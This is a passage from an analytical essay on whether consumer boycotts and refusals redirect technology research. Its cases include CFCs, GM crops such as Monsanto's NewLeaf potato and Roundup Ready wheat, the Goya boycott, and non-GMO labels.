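Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont stood to gain from the limits on CFCs. CFCs had become cheap and only slightly profitable, while companies expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that voluntarily, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont also expected its skill in research to give it an advantage over competitors.

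This story fits the market-size effect as well. DuPont did more research when it expected larger sales of substitutes, and the prospect of a law raised those expectations. The timing is less conclusive than it looks, because the science changed at the same times as the politics. Chemical companies said they had simply followed the science. But without legal limits, even a company that accepted the science would have had trouble selling a much more expensive coolant.

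The buyers who abandoned CFC sprays may also have affected DuPont's later decision. Their refusal and the ban that followed left American manufacturers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont therefore had less to lose in 1986 than if CFCs had still been a profitable business. This effect was slow and unplanned, and it influenced research only once new limits looked likely.

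### Estimates of what protest contributed

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated how much protests had contributed to past restraints on technology by comparing how likely each restraint was with and without them. He estimated that protests raised the likelihood of Europe's halt on new GM crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points, Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10 to 30, the first national bans on CFCs by 5 to 25, and the stricter international CFC rules agreed in 1990 by 1 to 10.

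Harrison's ranges are personal judgements based on two to four hours of research per case. He calls them confidence intervals, but he did not calculate them from data. He looked for cases in which protest might have made a difference, so his list can't show how often protest fails. He acknowledges that he might have missed important factors and that he has taken part in protests against AI.

Even if the estimates are right, they cover the effect of more than consumer refusal, because Harrison also counts demonstrations, campaigning organisations' work and public advocacy as protest. A boycott might account for most of the effect in one country and almost none in another. The estimates also concern whether a restraint happened, and a government can ban a product without changing what its makers research.

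### Whether there would be a law without refusal

Supporters of boycotts can accept that laws cause most of the change and still argue that legislators might never have acted if nobody had refused to buy. Refusal shows politicians that people care about an issue, and it can weaken the companies that would otherwise oppose a law. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) describes five cases in which mass pressure on companies and other institutions helped change government policy by making these institutions less able or willing to resist reform.

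Something similar may have happened with CFCs in Britain. The environmental group Friends of the Earth encouraged shoppers to boycott products containing them, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. Harrison thinks this helped governments strengthen the Montreal Protocol in 1990, though he notes companies may have changed sides because substitutes had become more profitable. In the United States, Johnson Wax and its competitors gave up CFC propellants before the federal ban, so they had less reason to fight it.

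Broccardo and colleagues concede much of this point. They say the biggest limitation of their analysis is that it takes people's values as fixed and so leaves out the effect of boycotts on public opinion and politics. A shareholder vote makes the news at most twice, when the company announces it and when it has the result, while a boycott can return to the news every time a famous person or institution joins. But they warn that a determined minority can win this way whether or not its goal would benefit society.

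The reply works better for some laws than for others. American shoppers turned against CFC sprays before the federal ban, and their refusal probably made the ban easier to pass. The limits on CFCs in refrigerators and foam did far more than the spray can ban to revive research, but no comparable refusal by American consumers preceded them. Those limits owed more to the ozone hole and to DuPont's interest in selling substitutes.

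Revlon's grant is hard to explain if refusal matters only when it changes the law, because the grant came long before the EU's bans. But Revlon could meet Spira's demand cheaply, whereas DuPont would have had to develop chemicals that few customers would buy while CFCs remained legal.

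## The view that refusal divides the market and leaves research alone

After American shoppers gave up CFC sprays, growing use of CFCs in other products made up for the lost sales. Sceptics about consumer refusal consider this normal. In their view, most people who object to a product in surveys buy it anyway. The few who do refuse it make it cheaper for everyone else or switch to a labelled alternative, and either way developers carry on with their planned research. Some sceptics add that competition between countries and companies will eventually get any useful technology adopted, whatever shoppers do.

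### What people say and what they buy

In July 2020, Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food brand Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Calls for a boycott spread on social media, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more Goya products. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used household purchase records to measure the net effect. The boycott generated 75% more discussion on social media than the buycott, according to SciTechDaily's *Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have an Impact?* (2022), but Goya's sales rose 22%. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

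Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, where many people bought the brand for the first time but did not keep buying it. In heavily Democratic counties, the boycott had a modest effect for up to eight weeks. Latino households, the brand's core customers, did not noticeably cut their purchases, perhaps because they were loyal to Goya or found it inconvenient to switch. If research follows expected sales, such brief changes give a company no reason to alter its research.

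In their published reply, *Comment on “Frontiers”*, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) warned against generalising from this case. Goya announced a large gift to food banks at the same time, which may have kept some customers from joining the boycott. Trump and his daughter Ivanka also posed with Goya products, which could have worked like a celebrity advertisement. The campaigners probably wanted Goya's board to discipline Unanue, and it censured him less than six months later. They may therefore have got part of what they wanted even though sales rose, which would fit King's finding that publicity matters more than lost revenue. The campaigners were not objecting to how Goya made its food.

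An experiment with fruit comes closer to the refusal of a technology. John Knight and his colleagues in New Zealand set up roadside stalls there and in Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the UK. Customers could choose fruit labelled as organic, as low in pesticide residue, or as genetically modified and "spray-free". In fact, all the fruit at each stall was the same and none was GM, and the researchers told customers this before they paid. The researchers changed the prices after every 50 customers to estimate how price affected the choice.

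At equal prices, organic fruit had the largest share in every country, according to Scitizen's *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* (2007). But when organic fruit cost 15% more than the market price and GM fruit 15% less, GM fruit came first in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany and took at least 30% in France and the UK. When the researchers offered the same choice in a survey, with the same price differences, people in New Zealand and Sweden mostly chose organic fruit and those in Germany chose low-residue fruit (The Cattle Site's *Consumers Likely to Choose GM if Benefits Clear* (2012)). Knight's team thinks people gave the survey answers they considered socially acceptable, but it inferred this from customers' comments and did not test it directly.

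Survey wording may explain some of the gap between general hostility to GM food and what people buy. In a European survey from the same period, many people strongly opposed GM food in general, but 51% said they would definitely or probably buy it if it contained fewer pesticide residues. Wording cannot explain the difference between the stalls and the paper version, since both offered the same fruit at the same prices. But the stalls were limited to one location in each country, and their GM fruit offered a benefit to the person eating it, whereas most GM crops then on the market mainly benefited farmers. The results therefore show that many shoppers will give up an objection for a better or cheaper product, but not how many would do so for the GM food that companies were trying to sell.

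### Why output falls by less than the boycott

Even people who keep their promise to refuse a product may reduce its output by less than they expect, because other buyers may purchase some of what they give up, an effect called leakage. Economists can estimate the size of this leakage with a partial equilibrium model, which *Epidemics in markets with trade friction and imperfect transactions* (2013) describes as a model of the market for a single good. In the model, the price settles where supply equals demand. Elasticities measure how much supply and demand respond to price. If supply has an elasticity of 2, a 1% higher price leads producers to supply about 2% more.

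Let the price and output both equal 1 before the boycott. At a price *p*, producers supply *p*^*a* and buyers want *p*^(−*b*), where *a* is the elasticity of supply and *b* is the elasticity of demand (without its minus sign). If a share *s* of buyers leaves and the rest respond to price as before, demand becomes (1 − *s*)*p*^(−*b*). At the new price, supply and demand are equal:

*p*^*a* = (1 − *s*)*p*^(−*b*), so *p* = (1 − *s*)^(1/(*a* + *b*)).

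Output equals *p*^*a*, so the boycott multiplies it by

(1 − *s*)^(*a*/(*a* + *b*)).

If 20% of buyers leave and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, output is multiplied by the square root of 0.8, so it falls by only 10.6%. If producers used to sell 100 units, they now sell 89.4. The remaining buyers used to buy 80 units and now buy all 89.4, so they take up 9.4 of the 20 units that the others stopped buying, or 47%.

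There is no leakage if the remaining buyers wouldn't buy more at a lower price. Leakage is also small if supply responds strongly to price, because producers then cut output instead of accepting a much lower price. With a supply elasticity of 4 and a demand elasticity of 1, the same boycott reduces output by 16.3%. With the elasticities swapped, it reduces output by only 4.4%, because a small price cut then leads other buyers to buy much more. The reduction is also 4.4% if the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is only ¼, as it might be for an orchard where the trees are already planted.

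Leakage can cross borders too. *Multiplayer boycotts in convex games* (2023), a mathematical study of boycotts in trade networks, gives the example of India, which became a major buyer of Russian oil after Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022. In one of the paper's simplest models, a boycott has very little effect unless a large group takes part. Because governments imposed these sanctions, the example is weak evidence of how shoppers behave, but it does show how quickly another large buyer can step in.

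Leakage protects research less well than it protects output, however. Companies choose their research according to the money they expect to earn, and the remaining buyers pay a lower price. Multiplying price by output gives the effect on revenue:

(1 − *s*)^((1 + *a*)/(*a* + *b*)).

When both elasticities are 1, revenue falls by the full 20%, as it would without leakage. It falls by less only if the remaining buyers respond strongly to price (*b* is greater than 1). With a supply elasticity of 1, revenue falls by 8.5% if the demand elasticity is 4, but by 25.7% if it is ½, which is more than the share of buyers who left. To argue that leakage leaves research unaffected, sceptics therefore need to show that other buyers spent more on the product, not just that they bought more of it.

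The formula also assumes many competing producers, so it suits a commodity such as maize better than a patented seed, whose owner can set the price. It describes only where the market settles and leaves out changes in people's values, which could drive more buyers away or bring some back.

### A separate shelf for those who refuse

Sceptics argue that a "made without" label makes refusal less of a threat, because the people who care most pay extra for the labelled product and have less reason to campaign against the main one, which everyone else goes on buying. The project in the earlier example costs $100 million and has an expected return of $125 million. The company would still go ahead if it lost 5% or 10% of that expected revenue to a labelled rival, and would drop the project only if it lost more than a fifth.

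Knight's team found some support for this view at its first stall, in New Zealand. Organic fruit's market share was the least sensitive to prices and to the arrival of GM fruit (Mather, Knight and Holdsworth, 2005, *Pricing differentials for organic, ordinary and genetically modified food*). GM fruit therefore competed mainly with ordinary fruit, while committed organic buyers kept buying organic.

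A Swiss experiment used real GM food. In 2005, Swiss voters had approved a five-year ban on genetically modified organisms in the country's agriculture. Three years later, researchers sold bread at market stands in five places, with labels showing whether it contained organic, conventional or GM corn. They first held a sale without the GM bread. *Do Political Attitudes Affect Consumer Choice?* reports that total sales rose when the GM bread was added, whereas some shoppers should have stayed away if they found GM food repellent. The researchers also concluded that political attitudes did not determine what people bought. This result is less secure than the sales figures, because they knew how customers had voted only from questionnaires that some chose to mail back.

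These results suggest that shops could have served both the customers who would buy GM food and those who would not. With few exceptions, however, European retailers chose not to sell it, even though the law would have allowed many of the products with a label, and many promoted organic food instead. Retailers often defended this by saying that GM food would put customers off. The stalls and market stands show that willing buyers existed, but a developer could not earn anything from them if no shop would stock its product.

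### Competition in the long run

The most ambitious sceptical argument is a theory of history from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies the governance of AI. He argues that military and economic competition determines which technologies survive. Societies that reject a technology offering a large advantage become poorer or weaker than those that adopt it, and eventually have to copy them or submit to them. On this view, when a country's shoppers refuse a powerful technology, the research mainly moves to rival countries.

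Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, makes a similar argument about technologies with uses throughout the economy. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar call the global spread of such technologies "waves". Suleyman lists 24 earlier examples, beginning with fire, according to a critical review from Air University, a US Air Force institution. As Harrison recounts, Suleyman acknowledges that some societies held out for a while, though all of them eventually gave in. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years.

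In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), Suleyman argues that inventors quickly lose control of their inventions once other people start using them, but that early decisions by technologists and societies can still shape the outcome.

Harrison replies that a technology that is certain to spread in the long run can still be held back for a year, a decade or three centuries. Dafoe partly agrees, since he thinks social groups have a good deal of freedom to steer technologies on a smaller scale. In an example involving buyers' tastes, Harrison says that ideas about masculinity favoured the development of petrol cars over electric ones in the early 20th century. He mentions the case only briefly, but if he is right, cultural attitudes helped direct research for decades before electric cars returned.

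The reply is more convincing about delay than about redirection. Japan's isolation restrained the use of technology in one country but did not change what others developed, since Europeans kept improving their ships and guns. Petrol cars are a better example of redirection, because the research itself changed direction.

Dafoe's argument also applies much more to some products than to others. A country gives up almost no power or wealth by rejecting mink coats, but it might give up a good deal by rejecting cheap electricity or higher crop yields. Even then, a country may need cheap electricity to compete but still be free to choose how to generate it. Suleyman was writing mainly about AI and synthetic biology, and the intense competition between AI developers makes his argument more plausible for AI than for most consumer goods.

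### Where the three views disagree

The main dispute over GM crops is whether buyers or governments stopped the research. If developers cancelled projects because supermarkets and food manufacturers would not buy the crops, buyers redirected research without a law, but the law was the main cause if developers cancelled them because governments had halted approvals. Sceptics would expect the same projects to have continued in countries where farmers could still plant the crops.

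The extra money that refusers pay for products with "made without" labels might fund better alternatives, or it might cover only certification and separate handling. Few households could refuse nuclear power, so if opposition changed research on reactors, it probably did so through politics rather than through buyers' choices.

The argument about fur depends on whether other buyers, especially in China, replaced the Western shoppers who refused it, and whether those buyers spent enough to keep the industry investing. With glyphosate, lawsuits and resistant weeds would have given companies reasons to look for other weedkillers even if no shopper had objected. The question is whether refusal explains any change in research that those pressures do not.

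## Genetically modified crops: refusing buyers or halted approvals?

Europe's supermarkets dropped GM ingredients at almost the same time as its governments stopped approving GM crops, and research on the crops in Europe fell sharply soon afterwards. The European figures alone therefore can't show whether buyers or governments made developers give up. North America is a better test because regulators there kept approving GM crops while some large buyers refused them.

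### Europe in 1998 and 1999

In 1996, British supermarkets were selling purée made from GM tomatoes. Two years later, the British supermarket chain Iceland Foods announced it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand products. According to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), nearly every major supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Europe eventually followed with similar announcements. Campaigners had pressed the retailers directly, and public opposition to GM food was growing. Between 1996 and 1999, it rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands.

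The EU authorised its last GM crop for planting in October 1998. In June 1999, environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all new applications until the EU had stricter rules, including ones on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The halt lasted until 2004 and is usually called a de facto moratorium, because the ministers stopped approvals without passing a ban.

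The moratorium covered sales and commercial planting, but developers could still apply to run field trials. If they ran fewer, it was because they no longer expected to sell the crops in Europe, and both supermarkets and ministers had given them reason to expect that they couldn't. The two causes were also connected. If protest made the moratorium much more likely, as Harrison estimated, the movement that led supermarkets to remove GM foods also helped bring it about.

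### What the trial counts show

Lheureux and Menrad found that trial notifications fell 76%, from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001. Other published figures differ but describe the same decline. An EU commissioner gave 88 for 2001 because his count included GM organisms other than plants. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a Nature Biotechnology news article copied on the campaign site GMWatch, gives a fall of 87%, based on an estimate of 33 notifications for 2002. The European Commission later counted 79% fewer notifications in 2002 than in 1997, the peak year in its data.

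Trials did not collapse in the United States. Developers there filed 900 to 1,100 notifications a year in the same period, and the annual total peaked at 1,141 in 2002.

The partial recovery of GM crop trials in Europe is more revealing than their fall. The moratorium on approvals ended in 2004, but supermarkets did not bring GM ingredients back. If approvals had been the only obstacle, trials of all the main crops should have recovered. According to European Commission figures, maize trials did, with 81 notifications in 2007 compared with 90 in 1998. Over the same period, notifications for all other crops combined fell from roughly 160 to about 30. The combined share of oilseed rape and sugar beet fell from more than a third of notifications between 1991 and 2001 to about 4% between 2001 and 2007.

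European farmers feed most of their maize to animals, and EU law does not require a label on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed. Developers therefore seem to have gone back to the crop supermarkets were least likely to refuse. But European farmers were already growing one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, so developers also had legal reasons to prefer maize. Spain, which received the most notifications, required a new one each year, which inflates the later figures.

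### Why developers said they cancelled projects

The European Commission's survey of developers ran from February to April 2002, using questionnaires and interviews. According to Times Higher Education, it covered all the major organisations in European plant biotechnology, including companies, universities and public research centres. Over the previous four years, 39% of all respondents and 61% of private companies had cancelled research projects on GM organisms. The NZ Herald wrongly reported the 39% as the share of research institutes and universities. At most a quarter of the public bodies had cancelled a project.

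CORDIS reports that about 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling a project, ahead of low public acceptance and an uncertain market. It is unclear whether this means 22% of everyone surveyed or 22% of those who had cancelled a project. In the first case, more than half of those who had cancelled gave legal uncertainty as their main reason. In the second, almost four in five had a different main reason, so consumers could have had much more influence.

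Unlike companies, universities and public institutes tended to cite a lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on innovation in genomics at Edinburgh University, attributed the lack of funding to politics. She told Nature Biotechnology that the Commission would have been reluctant to propose GM crop research that the European Parliament had to approve.

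The Commission drew two conclusions from the survey. CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* quotes the research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, complaining of the public's "unjustified fears and prejudice", while the study's researchers thought the main cause was the unclear legal situation. Busquin was speaking just after new EU rules had come into force, so he had little reason to keep blaming the law.

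An earlier survey gives the researchers some support. For *Agricultural biotechnology in the European Union*, Arundel (2001) asked every seed firm in six EU countries in May 1999 how it divided its research budget. The firms were spending about 10% on genetic engineering and expected this to rise to about 15% by 2002. Iceland and other retailers had already acted when the survey was done, and the ministers' declaration was a month away. The supermarkets' refusal had evidently not yet persuaded seed firms to plan cuts, although budgets change slowly and some chains had only just made their announcements.

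### Crops for shoppers and crops for farmers

Most GM crops on the market help farmers by resisting insects or tolerating weedkillers. Developers had also hoped to sell crops with qualities that shoppers would notice, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. In a 2009 study for Nature Biotechnology, Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett investigated why so few of these crops reached the market. UC Davis summarised the study in *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*.

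Zilberman and his colleagues traced the history of 558 innovations in product quality. Many of the breakthroughs in flower colour and fruit ripening dated from the 1980s. Research should then have grown through the 1990s as the first products reached the market, but innovation levelled off around 1998 and then declined. Zilberman said the drop seemed most closely linked to Europe's halt on approvals in 1998 and its effect on regulators elsewhere.

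Regulators and supermarkets both acted in 1998, so the timing does not favour regulators as the explanation. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group whose members would gain from looser regulation, also partly funded the study. That is a reason to want stronger evidence for the study's explanation, though not to doubt its count of innovations.

Halted approvals also can't explain by themselves why crops for shoppers did worse than crops for farmers, since both needed approval. Market size may be part of the answer. If getting a new crop approved costs $30 million, a developer that expects to earn $500 million from a maize trait can easily afford it, but the same cost would take three-quarters of the income from a tomato expected to earn $40 million. Stricter rules would then stop the tomato but not the maize.

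Refusal by shops would have a similar effect. Insect-resistant maize and soybeans mostly end up in animal feed, oil and syrup, where shoppers rarely notice them. A tomato with a longer shelf life has to be sold in shops under its own name, and its developer needs retailers to stock it. It must also be kept separate from ordinary tomatoes from the field onward, because shoppers won't pay extra for a quality they can't identify.

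Some of these crops would have failed anyway. The Flavr Savr, a slow-softening tomato from the Californian company Calgene, went on sale in the United States in 1994 with a label and a leaflet explaining how Calgene had modified it. According to Mohorčich, it remained in demand, but Calgene had never distributed fruit before and couldn't get its costs down. Staff had to empty some badly packed trucks with shovels. The tomato never made a profit, even though regulators had approved it. Trials of such crops also began to decline on both continents three years before the halt.

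Which types of developer withdrew may also have mattered in Europe. Lheureux and Menrad found that altered nutrients and ingredients made up 16% of the traits that small firms tested, compared with 9% for large companies. Public institutes and universities also did relatively more work on product quality than companies did. When these groups pulled back, research for shoppers therefore lost more than research for farmers. The two kinds of trait were about equally common in European laboratories, but traits for farmers accounted for 77% of those in field trials and traits for shoppers only 18%. Many ideas for better food seem to have been dropped after the laboratory stage, when development becomes expensive.

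### The potato that food companies refused

In 1995, Monsanto began selling the NewLeaf potato, which contains a microbial gene for a toxin against the Colorado potato beetle. North American farmers planted 1,800 acres of GM potatoes that year and 55,000 acres in 1998. By 2002, they were planting none, though no regulator had told them to stop. Reschke (2001) reported that the varieties were still registered in Canada when Monsanto abandoned them.

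A handful of food companies had been decisive. In 2000, McDonald's told its french-fry suppliers not to use the potato, according to Grist. Frito-Lay, the maker of Lay's crisps, asked its farmers not to grow GM potatoes, according to a newspaper report reposted by IATP, an American farm policy institute. Procter & Gamble asked Ronald Offutt, one of the country's largest growers, how soon he could supply only conventional potatoes for Pringles. He decided to stop growing GM potatoes, which had made up about 20% of his company's crop, IATP reports.

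Shoppers resisted GM food less when they had the choice. In 1999, Monsanto sold fresh GM potatoes in grocery shops on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where pesticides from potato fields had killed fish. It advertised the potatoes as better for the environment, and the whole crop sold at a premium. But the island's farmers also relied on McCain Foods, a major customer and the world's largest maker of frozen potato products. McCain then announced that it would stop buying GM potatoes because it expected consumers to object, and farmers couldn't afford to grow potatoes it wouldn't buy.

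Food companies could easily refuse GM potatoes because most potatoes were still conventional. Soybeans would have been harder to refuse, since about half of the American crop was already GM and food companies used soybeans in far more products. Frito-Lay also told its maize farmers to stop growing GM varieties for its snacks, but GM maize continued to spread because most maize went to other buyers. Frito-Lay's refusal therefore helped to end the GM potato but barely affected GM maize.

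Other factors explain some of the potato's troubles. CropChoice's *Monsanto shelves transgenic potatoes* (2001) reported that potato prices were low and farmers were unwilling to pay Monsanto's technology fee. Growers could also use a new insecticide, imidacloprid, which controlled both the beetles and the aphids that spread potato viruses, while the original NewLeaf resisted only the beetles. These disadvantages help explain why the potato never won more than 5% of the seed market, and perhaps why plantings slipped to 45,000 acres in 1999. But they do not explain why plantings then disappeared within three years. The insecticide was already available when NewLeaf was expanding fast, and from 1998 Monsanto also sold a version that resisted a virus. Dave Hammond, who had managed Monsanto's seed potato operation in Maine, said farmers "weren't buying it because their customers wouldn't buy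 it", according to CropChoice's *Monsanto Closes East Coast Seed Potato Plant*.

In March 2001, Monsanto confirmed that it would stop selling the seed after that spring (Kilman, 2001, *Monsanto's Genetically Modified Potatoes Find Slim Market, Despite Repelling Bugs*). The company had also been developing a potato that resisted late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine, and another that would absorb less cooking oil. It chose instead to concentrate its biotechnology on four major crops. This fits the view that buyers can redirect research without a new law, but the research moved from GM potatoes to other GM crops.

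A similar refusal had ended what Mohorčich describes as the first commercial GM crop. Chinese farmers began planting virus-resistant tobacco in 1992, and China withdrew it between 1995 and 1997 after American cigarette manufacturers and other buyers worried that smokers would reject it.

Work on GM potatoes later resumed at Simplot, an American potato company that had long supplied McDonald's. In November 2014, US regulators cleared its Innate potato, which forms less of a suspected carcinogen when fried. Simplot used only potato genes, which surveys had found consumers disliked much less than genes from other species. Refusal may have influenced this design, though Simplot could have had technical reasons too. McDonald's still said it had no plans to buy the potato, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *McDonald's says 'no plans' to adopt new GMO potato* (2014). Simplot nevertheless developed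 a second version that resists disease and needs less spraying, but McDonald's rejected that too, Fortune (2016) reported.

### The wheat that export buyers refused

Monsanto's Roundup Ready wheat tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, so farmers can spray a field without killing the crop. After six years of field tests, the company gave up on it in May 2004, when its applications in Canada and the United States were still pending and no regulator had rejected it.

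The Canadian Wheat Board (2004), which sold all of western Canada's wheat, said that customers for 87% of the previous year's spring wheat had refused to buy GM wheat. Canada had no system for keeping GM and conventional wheat apart well enough to satisfy them, so if a few farmers had planted GM wheat, all the others could have lost their customers. Even farmers with no objection to GM crops therefore had a reason to oppose GM wheat.

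But foreign buyers refused partly because of foreign law. Mullins (2003), in *Canadian Controversy Over Roundup Ready Wheat*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, explains that farmers feared the EU's moratorium and Japan's zero tolerance for unapproved GM imports. They remembered how sales to the EU had fallen after Canada began growing GM canola, a type of oilseed rape. The EU bought $195 million of Canadian canola in 1995, or 19% of Canada's canola exports, but only $12 million in 1997, or less than 1%. The EU had not approved all the Canadian varieties, so importers had a legal reason not to buy, whatever shoppers thought.

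The law can't explain all of the refusal, though. The EU, Japan and North Africa bought almost 40% of Canada's wheat exports, but the buyers of 87% of spring wheat objected. Some of the other buyers may also have faced import rules, but many were probably worried about how their customers would react.

Monsanto gave different reasons. Its press release, in GMWatch's *Monsanto drop GM wheat!* (2004), said that farmers were planting almost 25% less spring wheat than in 1997 and that the new wheat would benefit only some of them. A spokesperson told The Western Producer (*Monsanto shelves GM wheat*, 2004) that the lack of support from farmers had played a role but pressure from activists had not. The US National Association of Wheat Growers, which supported GM wheat and had no reason to side with the campaigners, also said that the market was not ready. Farmers also objected that stray Roundup-tolerant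 wheat would be harder to kill in the next year's canola, and some disliked depending on Monsanto for another crop.

Monsanto stopped breeding and field-testing the wheat, and in June it withdrew its applications everywhere, according to U.S. Wheat Associates' *Monsanto Withdraws Roundup Ready Wheat Regulatory Submissions* (2004). GMWatch reported that Canada's agriculture department also ended its tests of the wheat it had developed with Monsanto. Monsanto said it would reconsider when other GM wheat traits were ready, which it expected in four to eight years.

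Wheat was a small part of Monsanto's research, taking less than $5 million of a $500 million budget in 2004. Mail & Guardian's *Monsanto climbdown on GM wheat* (2004) put the total cost at hundreds of millions of dollars over seven years, but spending would have had to be many times higher in earlier years to reach that total. Monsanto moved the money to maize, cotton and oilseeds, including crops that tolerate drought and cold. As with the potato, refusal by large buyers changed which GM crops the company worked on, but most of its GM research continued.

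### Where the research went

Large companies had already moved research and trials out of the EU by the 2003 survey, according to Times Higher Education, and Tait expected their headquarters to follow. In January 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing crops meant only for European farmers. It blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians.

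BASF's experience with the Amflora potato shows why politicians were on that list. The potato produced starch for industrial uses such as paper, so food shoppers had little opportunity to refuse it. The application dated from 1996, but the EU did not approve the potato until 2010. BASF withdrew it soon afterwards, and in 2013 an EU court annulled the approval. Regulatory delay is a much better explanation for this than lost customers. FarmingUK's *EU is stifling gene editing tools, plant breeding firms warn* reports that European plant breeders complained about the law again after a 2018 court ruling placed gene-edited crops under the GM rules.

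Some money could have gone to conventional breeding instead. Breeders can use DNA tests to find seedlings that carry a useful gene and then cross them in the ordinary way, a method called marker-assisted breeding. It avoids most of the objections to GM crops, so a shift towards it would be a clear case of redirection. Monsanto was developing a healthier soybean oil through conventional breeding when it gave up GM wheat. But in 1999, before the refusal could have had much effect, European seed firms were already spending most of their research money on methods other than genetic engineering. Food Ingredients First reported a concern that hostility to GM crops had pushed all crop science, including marker-assisted breeding, down the EU's list of research priorities.

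Public laboratories did not make up for the companies' withdrawal either. Universities and research institutes filed about half of European trial notifications in 2002 but only 15% in 2007. Lheureux and Menrad also cite an analysis of scientific publications that found falling output in European plant biotechnology and linked it to the unclear legal situation. China, meanwhile, had built the largest plant biotechnology research capacity outside the United States.

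Farmers elsewhere kept adopting GM crops throughout the dispute. The worldwide area grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, while Europe was turning against them, and reached 185.1 million in 2016. Nearly all of it was soybeans, maize, cotton and canola. The EU had about 100,000 hectares of a single crop, insect-resistant maize in Spain. American trial notifications fell by about a quarter from their peak, to 867 in 2007, a modest decline beside Europe's. The sceptics are therefore right that research on the four big crops continued for other buyers, but they are wrong about potatoes and wheat, which North American developers abandoned although the law had not stopped them.

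### What would settle the dispute

Company records would be the best evidence, especially if they gave the date and intended market of each cancelled project. Many cancellations between Iceland's announcement in 1998 and the ministers' declaration in June 1999 would suggest that buyers' refusal was the cause, particularly if they affected food crops but not other crops. If most cancellations came later and affected every type of crop, the halt on approvals would be the more likely cause.

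Non-food crops also help separate the two explanations, because European supermarkets had no reason to refuse them but regulators still had to approve them. Lheureux and Menrad found that trials of GM cotton and tobacco had almost disappeared from the EU by 2001, which favours regulation over buyer refusal as the explanation. But there had never been many such trials, and cigarette makers had already shown that they might refuse GM tobacco.

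Flowers would be a better example, and the 558 innovations that Graff and his colleagues traced include both flower colour and fruit ripening. If research on GM flowers declined as steeply after 1998 as research on GM fruit, supermarkets and shoppers can't have been the main cause. If flower research held up while fruit research collapsed, halted approvals can't have been the main cause.

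## "Made without" labels: non-GMO food, hormone-free milk and organic certification

European supermarkets removed GM ingredients for all their customers. Most American supermarkets kept selling them, and shoppers who objected came to rely on "made without" labels. These labels have built markets worth billions of dollars. Their effect on research depends largely on how hard it is to do without the technology. A company may need to pay for research if it has to replace what it gave up, but not if it can go back to an older method.

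### How a certified label works

A certified label has a written standard that defines what producers must avoid and how much accidental contamination their products may contain. An independent auditor checks that the product meets the standard. The producer pays for the audit and hopes to recover the cost by charging a premium.

The leading American label for non-GM food comes from the Non-GMO Project, a nonprofit that began certifying products in 2010. The label allows up to 0.9% GM material, according to Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021) in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*. The project's auditors trace ingredients back through suppliers, check that suppliers keep GM and non-GM crops apart, and use laboratory tests. By 2021 the project had verified more than 60,000 products, and sales of verified products had passed $26 billion in 2019.

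Very little of a label's price premium may reach crop breeders. In states that debated GM labelling laws, non-GMO breakfast cereals cost about 30 cents an ounce, while the GM cereals of the three largest makers cost about 25 cents. Some of this difference has other causes, since many non-GMO cereals are also organic or whole-grain. On a 12-ounce box, the difference is 60 cents. If a tenth of that reached the farmer, the farmer spent a tenth of that share on seed, and the seed company spent a tenth of what it received on research, a million boxes would pay for $600 of research.

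Food companies and growers can support research more directly. A company can finance its own breeding programme, or growers can lobby for public research money, as American organic farmers have done. But producers have little reason to want new research if they can meet a standard with existing seed.

### Vermont's labelling law

In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring a label on food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight. It took effect on 1 July 2016 and lasted 28 days before Congress and President Obama overrode it with a national labelling law, which became binding in 2022. Adalja and colleagues studied breakfast cereal sales in about 10,000 American grocery shops from 2012 to 2017 to separate the effect of Vermont's label from the effect of the public argument about it.

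The researchers first examined 55 new non-GMO cereals that went on sale in 9,590 shops before the law took effect. They measured awareness by how often people in each state searched Google for "GMO". The new cereals sold better where and when these searches were more common, and the searches accounted for about a third of their early sales. *Awareness, not mandatory GMO labels, shifts consumer preference* (Fleischman, 2022) reports that the published version of the study gives 36%. In a simulation without the surges of interest that came with labelling campaigns, cereals launched during those campaigns had an average market share of 0.46% instead of 0.65%.

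Adalja and colleagues found no sign that shops had produced this pattern by cutting prices or stocking more non-GMO cereals where interest was high. They also found that searches made a year later did not predict sales, which further suggests that awareness at the time mattered. They acknowledge that some people may have searched because they already wanted to avoid GM food.

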